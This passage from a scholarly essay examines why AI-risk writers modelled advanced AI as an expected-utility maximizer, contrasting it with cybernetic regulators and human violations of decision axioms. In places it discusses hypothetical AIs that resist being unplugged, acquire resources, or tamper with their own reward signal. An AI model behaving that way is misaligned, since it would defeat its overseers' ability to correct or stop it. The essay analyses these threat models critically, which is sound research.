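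How far the agent goes then depends on its rule for choosing. Suppose one battery gives a 96 percent chance of success and a second would raise it to 97. A planner that accepts anything above 95 percent stops at one battery. A maximizer takes the second too, unless the drawbacks of getting it outweigh the extra chance of success. The thesis as worded therefore doesn't require expected-utility maximization, although Omohundro's picture of a machine that keeps acquiring resources comes much closer to requiring it.

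LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Bostrom as saying that one can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these instrumental values, but not the specific actions it would take. Yudkowsky concluded that most AIs would be extremely dangerous merely because they were indifferent to something people value.

### Utility over the world, not reward

Some of these writers specified which kind of agent they had in mind. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found. In a footnote, they explained that they meant a future system whose utility function assigns value to states of the world, not the reinforcement learning agents of the day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward.

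They left out reward learners for two reasons. A reward learner might take control of its own reward signal. It might also never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. Omohundro had made a similar choice when he based his chess robot's utility on real games instead of a count of wins in an internal register, which the robot could increase without playing.

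Muehlhauser and Helm were thus choosing among maximizers. They did not want AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, as their model, and they called the Legg–Hutter measure only a preliminary step because it scores agents on reward alone. Because of this choice, a reinforcement learner that tampers with its reward and then does nothing else doesn't count against their argument, and success in training reward learners doesn't show that anyone could build the agent they described.

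Muehlhauser and Helm also replaced the word "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". People associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as honesty, and may assume that a very intelligent machine would have them. A superoptimizer is just very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. They wrote that one built to maximize paperclips need not have the modesty to decide that it had made enough. That is true, but it follows from the goal they gave the machine and not from their definition, which also covers a machine that is extremely good at keeping a room at 20°C.

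### Reasons for choosing the model

Writers described a machine by its utility function partly to avoid human assumptions and partly because the description covers any goal. Bostrom held that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If so, nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do by asking what a wise person would want. A writer who uses a utility function can draw conclusions without specifying the goal, so Omohundro could make the same argument about machines that seek money, peace, happiness, chess wins or proofs.

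The model also let people make predictions about machines without knowing their design. Omohundro wanted his argument to hold whether a system used neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers. In 2007 it was unclear which of these would lead to advanced AI, so a forecast tied to one of them could easily have become irrelevant.

However, covering every goal makes it harder to predict anything. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, discusses Omohundro in a part also posted online as *AI prediction case study 5*. They argue that general claims about agents with utility functions are mostly true only when the goals are fairly simple. A complicated utility function could forbid theft, murder and staying switched on. They consider the assumption of simple goals relatively justified, because human morality is probably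 hard to encode in a computer.

Writers who share the model can disagree about what follows from it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects Omohundro's view that AIs will almost inevitably seek to improve themselves. But Salib also describes AIs as maximizing objective functions, and he explains that he writes about their goals and fears as a metaphor for how they will act.

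The maximizer also became the model for AI risk because it seemed to describe the limit of competence. Omohundro called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" toward which self-improving systems move. A long process of improvement may end there, but we can't infer from this how far along any particular machine is. A machine could be dangerous, or very useful, well before it reached that point.

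In 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, asked why some writers still treated the expected-utility maximizer as the standard example of a dangerous AI. The question, *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?*, drew several explanations. One reply was that there were no good formal models of goal-directed systems weaker than the maximizer, so people didn't really know how to reason about such systems. Another was that a maximizer is close to stable when it examines and modifies itself, so predictions about it may still hold afterward. A third commenter thought the model was a holdover from before people understood the power of machine learning.

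It is plausible that these writers used the maximizer because they lacked a weaker model that predicted as much. Weaker models did exist. Simon's good-enough rule was one, and Good had allowed probabilities to be ranges. The person who cited the lack of a weaker model also mentioned that Robert Aumann had worked out a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom. In that version the utility function is no longer unique, so it gives a less definite answer about what an agent will do. Using a weaker model would have meant giving up some of the predictions that made the maximizer attractive.

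### A forecast or a clear case

Some of these reasons support the claim that advanced AI will be a maximizer, while others show only that a maximizer is the clearest case to reason about. Omohundro forecast that advanced AI would be a maximizer, and his forecast depends on his account of self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Helm only specified the kind of machine they wanted to discuss. The lack of a better formal model is a reason to study maximizers, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build one.

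Armstrong and colleagues separated several readings of Omohundro. They considered the weak reading, that an AI could develop his drives even if nobody programmed them in, almost certainly true, but thought the strong reading, that AIs very likely would, depended on assumptions he had not established. They also suggested treating his agent as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves for human buyers and sellers. Designers could then explain how their system differs from the model and whether the differences make it safer. The chess robot that counts its percentage of wins would be a simple case, because a designer can say exactly which drive the change removes and which it leaves.

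If a machine became far more capable than people but kept its inconsistent preferences, Omohundro's forecast would be wrong. The maximizer could still be useful as a simplified model, just as supply and demand curves are useful even though shoppers are sometimes careless. But someone who uses the model this way has to show that a machine is similar enough to a maximizer in the ways that matter before concluding that it will resist being unplugged because a maximizer would.

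## Did setpoint regulation lose on its merits?

Muehlhauser and Helm were choosing between two kinds of maximizer, but cybernetics had offered a different model, the regulator, in the 1940s. One of the field's founding essays grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

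Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that all purposeful behavior, in animals as well as machines, requires this kind of feedback. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the glass swings more and more widely until the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots in the same way, so they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback. Regulation could therefore have failed either as a theory of animals or as a way to build machines.

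### Ashby's homeostat

The thermostat that Levine imagined connecting to an air conditioner would go on cooling a cold room forever. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a regulator that could recover from that kind of mistake. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes this machine, the homeostat, which consists of four connected units and works as follows:

1. Each unit has a pivoted magnet on top. When the magnet turns away from its central position, the unit sends the other three a current roughly proportional to the deviation.
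2. Each unit has controls that set the direction and strength of every current it receives. The currents then push its magnet one way or the other.
3. Under some settings, the magnets come to rest at the center and return there if somebody pushes them. Under others, each movement amplifies the next and the magnets swing away.
4. When a magnet has turned about 45 degrees, a rotary switch moves to its next position, which brings in new settings that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. It moves again every two or three seconds while the magnet stays that far out.
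5. Once a group of settings brings the magnets back to the center, the switches stop.

The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. In one test, Ashby set a single unit to act on itself, then reversed one of its connections. The magnet swung away, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fiber, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine found settings that kept the magnets stable, but the magnets became unstable when he removed the fiber.

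Ashby compared the homeostat to an automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backward, it will respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and will keep doing so. A homeostat would respond the same way at first, but would then change its settings until it found some that leveled the plane. It would do this without a utility function, probabilities or a model of the aircraft.

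Ashby was frank about the homeostat's weaknesses. It doesn't improve gradually, because a failed setting gives it no information about which one to try next. When it adapts to a new environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the old one. It also reacts only after something has started to go wrong, so it can't avoid sudden dangers. Ashby pointed out that animals share this last weakness, which is why cats stalk their prey and why the first dose of rat poison must be lethal. He was trying to copy the brain, so he counted shared failures as evidence for his model, although an engineer would consider them faults.

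Random search is also slow when many things must be right at once. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each with two positions, and only one combination is stable. At three seconds per trial, finding it by random guessing would take about 36 days on average.

### McCulloch's circular preferences

An animal with several goals must choose between them. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch pictured each goal as a feedback circuit in the nervous system, and choice as one circuit inhibiting another. If the circuits form a hierarchy, each can inhibit all those below it. But three circuits can form a ring, in which A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A. The animal will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* showed that six neurons are enough to produce these circular preferences.

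Warren McCulloch published the argument in 1945, a year after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book made transitivity an axiom. He cited only his own earlier paper with Walter Pitts, so he was not replying to them. He wrote that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had already found circular preferences under constant conditions. He concluded that there can be no common scale of values, and that circular preferences show a higher order of consistency.

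Circular preferences are consistent in the sense that the same net will make the same choice every time. But the department head who took money from Mr. S. could still exploit the animal, because a dependable cycle is the easiest kind to exploit. McCulloch did show that a purposeful system need not have a utility function. Marschak could have accepted that, since he was describing how people should choose, not how their nerves work.

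### Planning and trade-offs

One explanation for the decline of regulation is that regulators could not look ahead or weigh one goal against another. The claim that they could not look ahead is only partly right, because Rosenblueth and colleagues already included prediction in their account of feedback. In their examples, a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both.

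Planning a series of actions, however, is harder than predicting a path. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, by the neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin, lists planning among the main difficulties of the traditional feedback theory of animal behavior. The theory explains when an animal should want food, but not how it works out the steps to get some. The theory lacked a way to plan, but adding one would not have required giving up the setpoint. The General Problem Solver also worked by reducing the difference between its current state and a goal, and it could plan.

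The charge about trade-offs is harder to answer. Suppose one boiler heats a bedroom and a study, and both should be at 20°C. On the low setting, the bedroom is at 20°C and the study at 16°C. On the high setting, they are at 22°C and 19°C. Neither setting removes both errors. If the controller minimizes the sum of the errors, it chooses the high setting, which has a total of 3 degrees compared with 4 for the low setting. If errors in the bedroom count three times as much, it chooses the low setting, because the total is still 4 there but rises to 7 on high.

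A controller that picks the setting with the smallest weighted sum of errors is already maximizing a score. If it is unsure what each setting will do, it can weight each possible sum by its probability and pick the setting with the lowest average, which maximizes expected utility. A designer could avoid this by ranking the rooms in order of priority, but then a controller that ranked the bedroom above the study would let the study freeze to prevent a slight error in the bedroom. So regulation lacked a good method for making trade-offs, and the obvious remedy was to adopt the one used in utility maximization.

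### Optimal control

Control engineers, who built regulators, adopted the language of optimization themselves. *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)*, a 2020 blog post that reproduces a history by Sutton and his longtime collaborator Andrew Barto, says the term "optimal control" came into use in the late 1950s for the problem of designing a controller that minimizes or maximizes some measure of a system's behavior over time. Bellman's dynamic programming was one approach. In the same period, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow found general conditions that an optimal control must satisfy, and Rudolf Kalman worked on linear systems where the measure to be minimized is a sum of squares.

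A small problem of Kalman's type shows what this change meant for regulators. A room is one degree from its setpoint, and a controller can change the temperature by any amount each minute. The cost for each minute is the square of the error plus the square of the change. Removing the whole error at once gives a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2. Removing half of the remaining error every minute gives 1.67, and the best rule, removing about 62 percent of it every minute, gives 1.62.

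The engineer has solved an optimization problem, but the resulting device is a setpoint regulator that measures an error, multiplies it by 0.62 and acts to reduce it. Like Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, the device need not maximize anything itself, even though its designer did. Optimal control therefore gave engineers a new way to choose a regulator but did not show that regulators were inferior.

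Optimal control did give AI a ready-made mathematics of maximizing, but rather late. In Sutton and Barto's account, work on optimal control and trial-and-error learning stayed mostly separate until the late 1980s, when the two came together to form modern reinforcement learning. The merger can help explain that field's vocabulary, but not why AI researchers showed so little interest in homeostats in the 1960s.

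### The turn to symbolic AI

Another explanation is that cybernetics lost funding and prestige to symbolic AI, the approach of programs such as the General Problem Solver and STRIPS. There is good testimony that researchers lost interest. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton (1981) recall early hopes that networks of simple, neuron-like parts would organize themselves. They write that the networks did nothing very interesting, that critics such as Marvin Minsky explained why, and that most researchers moved to symbolic methods. Barto (2019) gives a similar account in *Reinforcement Learning*.

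Both describe a decline in research on learning, which hurt maximizers as well as regulators. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned from reward, but their next paper was entirely about classifying patterns. Barto thinks many researchers believed they were studying trial-and-error learning when their programs were being corrected with known answers. The symbolic programs that replaced these networks mostly had goals they could complete. The turn to symbolic AI can explain why cybernetics faded, but not why maximizers eventually took its place.

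To test the claim about money, a historian would have to compare grants to cybernetic and symbolic laboratories during the 1960s, and find out whether projects on regulation did worse than other cybernetic projects. Military support for adaptive networks did not end altogether, since the Air Force paid for Barto and Sutton's work from 1977 to 1980.

### Klopf's heterostat

That contract grew out of an attack on homeostasis. Ashby had concluded that homeostasis was the goal of much, if not all, normal adult behavior. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, replied that "Animals are not homeostats, they are heterostats". A heterostat is a system that uses feedback to try to maximize some internal variable, whether or not it succeeds.

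Klopf argued that animals seek pleasure, and that something can be necessary for their survival without being their ultimate goal. In his view, evolution has made the things that keep animals alive pleasurable, so they work hard to stay fed and warm, but only as a subgoal. This would also explain why they explore and play when they have no bodily need to meet.

He thought the same was true of single neurons. For a neuron, excitation is pleasure and inhibition is pain. It multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of the synapse, or connection, that carries it, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. It then learns by three rules:

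- Only synapses that were active in making the neuron fire, or in opposing it, can change.
- If further excitation follows, the excitatory synapses among them grow stronger.
- If inhibition follows, the inhibitory synapses among them grow stronger.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and three synapses are active, with strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The total is 0.9, so the neuron fires. If excitation follows, the first two strengths might rise to 0.7 and 0.6, raising the total to 1.1. If inhibition follows, the third might change to −0.4, lowering the total to 0.7, and the neuron would no longer fire in response to the same signals. Klopf took the timing from conditioning experiments, in which a reward or punishment works best about 0.4 seconds later and has no effect after a few seconds.

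Klopf saw that a neuron could also raise its score by setting its excitatory synapses to the limit and its inhibitory ones to zero. It would then learn nothing, so he chose rules that prevent this. Legg and Hutter later found the same problem with agents that control their own rewards. Klopf also conceded that a neuron following his rules could not, in general, reach the maximum score.

He admitted that his reasoning for the theory was loose. He supposed that neurons in a brain are like people in a society, took from Aristotle the idea that people seek happiness, and inferred that neurons seek it too. He then extended the claim to families, cities and nations, arguing that any system made of heterostats must itself be a heterostat. That doesn't follow, since fishermen who each try to catch as much as possible can leave their village with less.

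### What Barto and Sutton took from Klopf

Klopf had more influence than his arguments alone might have given him. He was the Air Force's project engineer on the contract under which Barto and Sutton tested his ideas, and they thanked him first in their report. They later dedicated the second edition of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning to his memory. This is the kind of evidence needed to argue for Cold War influence, because a scientist working for the sponsor proposed a maximizing model and the sponsor paid researchers to investigate it.

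Barto and Sutton called it a "subtle but important point" that an animal may seek certain sensations and survive as a side effect. But they argued that neither homeostasis nor optimizing a function adequately explained even the simplest animal learning. They noted that when an animal or machine has several measures of success, the best result may be unclear unless someone can combine the measures into a single number. A maximizer with several goals therefore needs weights for them, just as the boiler's controller does.

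Regulation still appeared in Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work as a task for a program to learn. In 1983, they and Charles Anderson trained a program to balance a pole by penalizing it whenever the pole fell. A control engineer would have recognized this as a job for a regulator.

### Reward as the reduction of need

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) later showed that seeking reward and keeping the body stable can be the same thing. It defines an animal's "drive" as the distance between its internal state and its setpoint. The reward for an action is how much it reduces this drive, so food is rewarding to a hungry animal and can be unpleasant to a full one.

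Suppose an animal starts 3 units from its setpoint and each later reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The table compares three ways of returning to the setpoint.

| Drive after each step | Rewards | Plain total of rewards | Discounted rewards | Discounted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.90 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.71 | 2.9 |
| 4, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.42 | 5.8 |

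The path with the most discounted reward also has the least discounted drive. This is true in general, because if D₀ is the starting drive and γ the discount factor,

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted drive

The first of the proof's two conditions is that γ must be less than 1. Without discounting, every path in the table is worth 3, so the animal has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

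The second condition is that the paths end at the setpoint. Suppose the animal in the example has only two steps. One path takes its drive to 0 and then up to 1, and the other takes it to 2 and then to 0. The first path has less discounted drive (0.9 against 2) but also earns less discounted reward (2.1 against 2.8).

Because this kind of animal learns from reward, it can act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, rats received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, they got the signal without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same, which an ordinary thermostat could not do.

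The agreement between reward and stability is easy to break. If tasty food carries a bonus unrelated to need, the simulated animal overeats. Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, and each portion adds one unit and carries a bonus of 4. The animal eats until it is 2 units above its setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory also covers only rewards tied to a bodily variable, and they leave novelty and social rewards for future work. Their proof therefore does not address Klopf's view that a need for stimulation drives people to explore. It does show that a learner need not give up setpoints to plan or anticipate, and some researchers now propose building AI on this principle.

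Some evidence does count against simple feedback as an account of animal behavior. Rats quickly learn to run for milk they can drink but not for milk delivered straight to the stomach, though both meet the same need. The work that replaced simple feedback did not show, in any comparable test, that it was a worse way to build machines. Ashby had a working homeostat, while Klopf's report left even small networks of heterostats to future research. Barto and Sutton measured their programs mainly against earlier learning networks. A fair test would give the same task, information and computing power to an open-ended maximizer and to a regulator that can learn and plan, then compare how well each performed and how much damage each caused while learning.

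## Are human violations mistakes or counterevidence?

Since the 1950s, experiments on people have contradicted expected utility theory about as badly as the experiments on rats contradicted simple feedback, yet the theory remained the standard for rational choice and later became the standard for machines. Its defenders attributed the results to human error, while its critics counted them as evidence against the theory.

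### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage some awkward questions at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Allais set his prizes in francs, but *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that defends the usual answers, gives the best-known pair of questions in euros.

- **First choice.** Option A is €1 million for certain. Option B is a 10 percent chance of €5 million, an 89 percent chance of €1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
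- **Second choice.** Option C is an 11 percent chance of €1 million. Option D is a 10 percent chance of €5 million. Otherwise each pays nothing.

Most people choose A and D, and no utility function fits both answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of €1 million and €5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), and therefore 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

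Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1)

These contradict each other whatever the two utilities are. Saying that a person's first million matters more than the next four doesn't remove the contradiction, because that only makes u(5) smaller.

Savage gave the common answers himself. He then laid out the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, as in this table of prizes in millions of euros.

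| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million. Savage decided he would take the sure million, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote of the switch, "I have corrected an error".

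The table shows that A and D together violate the sure-thing principle, but someone who rejects that principle has no reason to change either answer. Someone who accepts it could also restore consistency by switching from A to B. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's reasoning against the objection that people cannot reason their way to consistency, but deny that his reasoning supports economists who claim to find the true preferences behind inconsistent choices.

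The layout may also have influenced Savage in a way unrelated to his argument. It divides the 11 percent chance in option C into chances of 1 percent and 10 percent. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that the paradox disappeared when the options were shown with their outcomes split up.

### Ellsberg's urn

Unlike Allais, Daniel Ellsberg of RAND did not tell people all the probabilities in the gambles he described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right color.

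| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | red | ⅓ |
| First | black | between 0 and ⅔ |
| Second | red or yellow | between ⅓ and 1 |
| Second | black or yellow | ⅔ |

Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. The first answer implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and hence that P(black) > P(red). Since there is only one prize, changing the utilities can't reconcile the two answers. No single set of probabilities fits both, but Savage's theory says every rational person has one.

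One response is to let the player keep a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its worst case. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, attributes this rule to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. It gives the common answers here, because red's ⅓ beats black's worst case of 0, and the ⅔ for black or yellow beats the worst case of ⅓ for red or yellow. Good, who also allowed probabilities to be ranges, would have permitted any bet that was best under some probability in the range, so his rule allows both the common answers and their opposites.

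Weirich prefers to keep expected utility and count the risk of betting on unknown odds as part of the outcome. Winning $100 on black would then be worth slightly less than winning $100 on red. This makes the common answers consistent, but a similar adjustment could excuse almost any pattern of choice, so the theory needs some limit on which differences between outcomes count. Davidson and colleagues likewise worried that every circular preference could be excused.

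Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their answers after reconsidering the axioms. Marschak, who had told businessmen to maximize expected utility, and Dalkey, who had suggested the money pump, cheerfully violated the axioms.

### Kahneman and Tversky keep the norm

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began a line of research called heuristics and biases. They argued that people judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which often work but also produce predictable errors, or biases. Their *Prospect Theory* (1979) reported how 95 people answered two hypothetical questions about sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

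| Choice | Option | Percentage choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20 |
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80 |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65 |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35 |

An expected-utility maximizer who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000 would also prefer a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000, because the second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. When Kahneman and Tversky changed the first choice from gains to losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. They also gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes, and 61 percent gave the more common answer to both of its questions.

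Prospect theory explains such choices by replacing both parts of the expected-utility formula. It says that people value gains and losses from a starting point instead of their final wealth, and that they weight outcomes by something other than probability, giving extra weight to certain ones. Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a description of what people do, not a recommendation. They expected people to violate the axioms when they had no chance to discover that their choices broke rules they would rather follow. This assumes that people would rather follow the axioms. Savage did in Allais's case, but the 1979 questions did not test whether the respondents would.

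Tversky and Kahneman's later work on wording made it easier to believe that violations are mistakes. In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people. When one program would save 200 of them for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent of subjects chose the first. When the first program was described as letting 400 people die, only 22 percent chose it. Both versions describe the same deaths, so answering them differently is harder to justify than the typical answers to Allais's questions.

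A bias is a departure from some standard, and expected utility was the standard. New violations could therefore count as human mistakes without counting against the theory as a norm. Moscati writes that philosophers have paid relatively little attention to the alternatives developed since the 1970s, mainly because they don't regard these theories as valid norms. Economists did use the alternatives to describe behavior, but none has won as much agreement as expected utility once had.

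### Yudkowsky's two cents

The same reading of Allais reached people interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's blog posts. *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2008) notes that Allais blamed the conventional idea of utility rather than human psychology, and adds that in 1953 the heuristics-and-biases movement was still two decades away. On this account, Allais mistook a human flaw for a flaw in the theory.

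Yudkowsky adapted the problem so that he could turn it into a money pump. Most people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $27,000 to a 34 percent chance of $24,000. Suppose such a person plays this game:

1. A switch starts at A. Before noon, the player pays a penny to move it to B.
2. At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die. Above 34, the game ends with no prize.
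3. Otherwise, A now pays $24,000 for certain and B gives a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000. The player pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

The player has paid two cents to leave the switch where it was. One commenter was happy to pay both pennies and compared them to an insurance premium.

In the follow-up *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky explained that neither preference is irrational by itself. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should choose the smaller prize both times, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should probably choose the larger one both times. Other commenters had proposed adding a utility for certainty, and he answered in the comments on *Zut Allais!* that raising a probability from 99 percent to near certainty must count for no more than raising it from 33 to 34 percent. Otherwise, new information about a die roll could reverse a person's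 preferences, as it does in the game.

These posts are about human reasoning, but they made it natural to expect that a better mind would choose differently from people. Omohundro had drawn a similar contrast in 2007 with his bird and the car bumper. Applying this expectation to Allais's choices requires assuming both that the common answers are mistakes and that a more capable machine would avoid them. Experiments on people can provide evidence only about the first assumption.

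### Reasons for the common answers

According to Mongin (2017), Allais intended a normative argument about "the rational man" and hinted that experiments could help to define rationality. On this view, if sensible people choose A and D after careful thought, their choices are evidence about what is sensible, not mistakes. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) argues that the two sides never found common ground because they disagreed about what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as a factual claim that observations could refute, while Savage treated axioms as general characterizations.

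*On The Independence Axiom* gives a reason for choosing A and D. The 89 percent chance that both options share has a different effect in each choice. In the first, it makes A's payoff certain, so a person who picks B gives up a guarantee and might get nothing. In the second, the person will probably get nothing whichever option they pick, so they have no guarantee to lose.

The philosopher Lara Buchak formalized this kind of concern in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by r(*p*). Here *p* is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r reflects how much the agent cares about the worse outcomes. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by *p* itself.

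Suppose r(*p*) = *p*², and the utilities of nothing, €1 million and €5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Option | Risk-weighted utility | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses A and D, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities chooses B and D. If r(*p*) = *p*, the two theories agree. Buchak argues that probabilities and utilities don't determine how an agent should trade a better worst case against a better average, and that rational people may make that trade differently.

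A drawback of Buchak's theory is that a risk-weighted agent may want to avoid free information. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, this agent can learn whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble on €5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for the sure million, so the agent takes the gamble. If it isn't, both options pay €1 million. Learning the answer therefore leaves the agent with the same prospects as B, which it ranked below A, so it would rather not know. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never prefers to avoid free information. Buchak accepts that declining free evidence can sometimes be rational.

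The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to using consistency as the test of good judgment at all. He thinks we should judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it. With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, he proposed in 2006 that people compare gambles one feature at a time:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better minimum.
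2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the largest prize.

In Allais's first choice, the minimums are €1 million and nothing, so someone following the rule picks A at step 1. In the second, both minimums are nothing, with chances of 89 and 90 percent, so they go on to step 3 and pick D. The rule doesn't multiply anything by a probability.

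Gigerenzer also uses Savage's own distinction between small worlds and the larger one, arguing that simple rules can do better when nobody knows all the outcomes and probabilities. There is good evidence for this. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of optimizing an investment portfolio and found that none consistently beat dividing the money equally. But Allais's choices are a small world, since he states every prize and probability. The success of simple rules elsewhere may explain why people use one in Allais's problem, but it doesn't show that they should.

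### Do people correct themselves?

Savage changed his answer after thinking about the axiom. If most people did the same, their first answers would look like mistakes by their own standards. Paul Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 by asking 29 people hypothetical questions like Allais's. They showed each person an argument against their answers, either Savage's or Allais's, and then asked the questions again. The most common response was still to violate the axiom.

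That was a small experiment without real money, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later one, with 147 subjects and real payments, that confirmed its result. At first, 60 subjects violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them complied after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had complied began to violate it after reading the case for Allais's answers, so the number of violators hardly changed. No subject read both arguments.

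Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different method with 110 people, mostly undergraduates. Subjects first decided whether to have a rule, such as transitivity or independence, determine some of their choices. They then chose among gambles that the experimenters had picked to get them to break the rules. When a subject's choices conflicted with a rule the subject had accepted, the experimenters showed the subject both. The subject could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both. Any decision could determine the subject's payment.

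About 85 percent of subjects accepted each of the six rules. Overall, when their choices between gambles conflicted with a rule they had accepted, subjects changed the choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time and dropped the rule only 13 percent of the time. These overall results seem to support Savage, but the results for independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's choices, are much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects an absurd opposite of each rule, to test whether they would accept any rule they were shown, and repeated the test of independence online with 500 people.

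| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, subjects made other changes. Far fewer people accepted the opposite rule, 14 percent in the laboratory and 25 percent online. But online, those who had accepted it changed their gambles to fit it as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Changing a choice to match a rule is therefore weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

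Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people corrected violations of the real rule more readily than violations of its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, leaving a conflict unresolved is weak evidence too, because it may show confusion instead of disagreement with the rule.

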